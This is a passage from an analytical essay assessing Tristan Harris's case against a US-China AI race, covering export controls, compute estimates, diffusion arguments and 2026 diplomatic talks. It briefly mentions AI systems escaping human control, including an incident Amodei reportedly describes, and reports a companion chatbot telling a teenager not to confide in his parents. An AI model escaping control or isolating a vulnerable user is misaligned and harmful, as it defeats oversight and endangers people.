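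He also wants to keep China from getting ahead. As Bauschard reports, he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

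If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, democracies can't use it to gain the year or two Amodei hopes for. They would need a longer lead, or they would need China to slow down as well. Amodei is pursuing both, since he wants continued controls on exports to China and talks with it on safety. His argument needs careful checking because he runs a company that profits from staying near the front, though that doesn't make him wrong.

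Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how an advantage in models would become military domination. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by treating AI as something that might escape human control when Americans build it but stays under Chinese control when China does. This is close to Harris's point about the swap.

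The accusation is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both possibilities. He says that Chinese projects will risk losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks is weaker, because earlier in the essay he describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and admits that similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

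Bauschard also warns about the danger of seeking a decisive advantage. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A rival has the most reason to prevent a lead big enough to settle the contest, even by force.

### What is left if people can control AI

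If Amodei is right that careful developers can keep advanced AI under control, Harris's point about the swap fails, because China might also build an AI that follows orders. The comparison with the Saxons fails too. If a lead could also become a decisive advantage, the race proponents' case would be very strong, because a country that won and governed AI badly could repair the damage later, while the loser might never get the chance. Social media is weak evidence about that situation, because no one stood to gain as much from winning that race.

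The social media argument is stronger if people can control AI but no lead is decisive, which is close to what Furman expects. A country could then get the best models first and lose much of the benefit through harm at home. On *Making Sense*, Harris gave an example that applies even if AI is perfectly obedient. In "The Intelligence Curse," Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in a badly governed state. A government that gets its money from oil has little reason to invest in schools or hospitals, and its citizens have little power to make it do so. If AI came to produce most of a country's income, its government could likewise lose its reason to invest in its people.

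This is a forecast, and China would face the same temptation, with fewer elections to restrain it. Harris also mentioned Norway, which put its oil money into a public fund. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, so its example supports his emphasis on governance but is less reassuring for a country that would have to build those institutions while the money was coming in.

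## Harris's alternative: competing to apply and govern AI

Harris thinks a country could benefit from AI without being the first to develop it, just as Norway benefited from oil without being the first to find it. He told Bartlett that the country that governs a technology well "wins in a kind of comprehensive sense," but he didn't say how to recognize the winner. His examples suggest he means a country with productive factories and farms, children who learn and stay mentally healthy, and armed forces strong enough to deter an attack.

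In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre count five separate contests between the United States and China. These include a race to invent the best models and a race to bring AI into the economy "while managing disruptions." The second is closest to what Harris has in mind.

Researchers can measure productivity, test scores and teenage depression, so they could compare countries on each. An overall score would be harder, because people disagree about how much economic growth is worth a given rise in depression. Harris's claim would also become true by definition if a country counted as having governed AI well whenever it ended up stronger. To test the claim, researchers would have to define good governance in advance and then see whether the countries that adopted it did better.

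For social media, Harris has come close to such a description. In his conversation with Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he imagined that a huge lawsuit had forced companies to redesign their platforms. In this scenario, feeds rewarded posts that people on opposing sides agreed with, and users could no longer republish someone's post to mock it. Researchers could test several of these changes one at a time, as the team that reordered posts on X did.

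### What he proposes

Harris's main proposals for AI are more conventional, and the history of social media supports some of them much better than others.

| Proposal | Support from the social media precedent |
|---|---|
| Product liability for AI companies | Strong |
| Limits on AI companions for children | Strong |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Fairly strong |
| Narrow AI for manufacturing, medicine and science | Weak |
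| An agreement with China | Almost none |

Harris wants AI companies to be liable for harm because he thinks social media companies kept the profits while the public suffered the damage. A company that had to pay for the injuries its chatbot caused would have a reason to prevent them. Liability works best when a court can identify a victim and trace the cause. It would do less to reduce polarization, which has no single victim, and a company could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

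Companion chatbots are the closest parallel to social media because their makers have a similar incentive. Harris told Bremmer in the GZERO Media interview that his organization had advised on the cases of two boys, aged 14 and 16, who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. He said the older boy's chatbot had told him not to confide in his parents. These cases show that the products can fail terribly, but not how often. Harris would still allow AI tutors that don't pose as friends and therapy programs that keep to set exercises.

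The precedent for AI whistleblowers is Frances Haugen, who in 2021 disclosed Facebook's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Harris points out that AI employees who speak out risk losing valuable stock options. He also supports whistleblowers for a reason unrelated to social media, which is that governments need to know what is happening inside the companies before AI research becomes automated, or they will have nothing to base a treaty on.

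The history of social media doesn't support the last two proposals, so they need other arguments. It doesn't show that specialized AI systems are more useful than general ones, and no country needed its rivals' cooperation to regulate its own platforms.

### Whether a country has to build AGI first

Bartlett objects that a country has to build AGI before it can govern it. This is partly right, because some rules depend on how people use a technology, which is hard to foresee. But governments can also govern a technology by agreeing not to build it. Harris mentioned blinding laser weapons, which a 1995 treaty banned before they became common in war.

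Armies could easily give up blinding lasers because they had plenty of other weapons. AGI would be much harder to give up if it did what its builders expect. When Bartlett brought up the slow response to global warming, Harris conceded that agreement gets harder the closer a technology is to the center of an economy, and that AI would be the hardest case yet.

Harris proposes narrow AI as the alternative to AGI, but he also praised China for putting the Chinese AI model DeepSeek into the messaging app WeChat. DeepSeek is a general-purpose model that can both write software and answer customers' questions. A strictly narrow system is more like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A country that built only systems like AlphaFold could stay well away from AGI, but it would give up much of what China is now deploying. If it instead used general models for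 particular jobs, it would still depend on somebody building them. Harris's answer to Bartlett therefore works best for a country that is willing to use general models some way behind the frontier.

### Whether China has chosen a different race

Harris based his account of China on a *New York Times* article by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, a technology analyst. In December 2025 he interviewed Xu and Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. They confirmed much of this account. Xu said that AI Plus, China's national plan for spreading AI through manufacturing and other sectors, does not mention AGI. Sheehan said that Beijing tells local officials to subsidize uses of AI that suit their area, not to pool the country's computing power for DeepSeek.

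Sheehan said that DeepSeek's founder believes in AGI and seems to think that reaching it will depend heavily on computing power. Harris raised the possibility of a secret state project, noting that China had begun to track the passports of DeepSeek's employees. Sheehan could not rule one out but thought it unlikely, because China had too few advanced chips and was encouraging officials all over the country to use them for other things.

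China is also selling AI to the public. Harris agreed with Bremmer's suggestion that China wasn't releasing AI into society the way America was. But at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Xu saw AI dolls on display among crowds of families. That December, China's internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including one requiring a reminder to take a break after two hours. California had passed a law on companion chatbots two months earlier.

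Chinese developers' ambitions have been easier to see in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Another developer, Z.ai, has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, according to James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. These projects don't prove that the companies are pursuing AGI, since large data centers can also serve people who use existing models, but they suggest that the industry is interested in more than modest applications.

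China still has far less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes a November report on Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

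The gap between the best models is much smaller. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He also warned against sacrificing safety to keep that lead.

American export controls explain much of China's chip shortage. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand at home. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which suggests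 that Chinese developers wanted more than they could legally buy. They are also short of money. Sheehan said venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021.

The Chinese government therefore seems to have chosen to emphasize applications, but the smaller scale of Chinese frontier models seems to be mostly the result of constraints. Looser export rules would help to show whether choice or constraint matters more. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Chinese companies used such a supply to train much larger models, Harris would lose his best example. The example is already awkward for him because the Chinese approach he admires is partly the result of American export rules meant to keep the United States ahead.

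His picture of America chasing a "god in a box" is too simple as well. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies often charge less or give their models away, so revenue is a poor measure of use. Still, the revenue shows that American companies are selling a lot of AI that people can use now.

### The case for diffusion

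Harris could use examples other than China to show that using a technology well can matter more than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained lasting economic leads through diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. It had trained many ordinary engineers who could use them.

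Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply Ding's argument to AI in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank. They think that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industries, and that China may be years ahead in using them. They cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. People resist technology they distrust, so Klaassen and McDonald expect safety testing and protections for workers to speed up adoption in democracies. Their argument gives Harris an explanation of how regulation could make a country stronger, which the social media precedent lacks.

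Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that virtual doctors at Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy, but in the original research the patients were simulated too, and the 93 percent was a score on medical exam questions. They also cite China's industrial robots, many of which do not use modern AI. Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

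Jason Furman reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In his interview with Sweet, he compares the best AI models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour, which are useful to racing drivers but irrelevant to almost everyone else. He also points out that people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone can use Claude even if their friends use ChatGPT. If he is right, being first could matter less to AI companies than it did to social media companies. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough.

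None of this shows that diffusing a technology widely means governing it well. Americans took up social media quickly and almost universally, and Harris thinks it harmed them. Ding's work supports the "applying" in Harris's "applying and governing" but barely addresses the governing. Ding's historical cases also took decades, and a country that falls behind may not have that long to catch up if AI speeds up its own development.

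### Whether China would agree

Harris's plan for the most dangerous systems depends on an agreement with Beijing. He compares advanced chips to uranium, because governments could monitor who has them. He gave Bartlett two precedents: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the treaty by which India and Pakistan share the Indus river system. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals, and India had suspended the Indus treaty seven months before the interview. A closer precedent is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though it required neither country to give up much.

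Xu told Harris that an agreement on AI was "very possible" if the two sides could build some trust. Sheehan called a binding agreement "quite unrealistic" for now, because security officials in each country would assume the other was cheating. He hoped for "safety in parallel," in which each country regulates AI for its own reasons and shares methods that work. A treaty might follow.

Rapley (2026) wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, on the eve of the September 2026 Washington summit, that Beijing took many of AI's risks more seriously than Washington did but had no intention of slowing down. Chinese officials regarded runaway self-improvement as an American problem that America was free to fix. Harris had told Bartlett that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want uncontrollable AI any more than Americans do. That may be true, but a country that doesn't expect to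 build such a system soon has less reason to accept limits on its own work.

After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military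 SI*).

The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the light coordination that Sheehan described. They show that the two governments can talk about AI while competing over it. But the red lines Harris wants would require limits on how capable each country's models may become and a way for each country to check the other's data centers, and none of the announced steps includes either.
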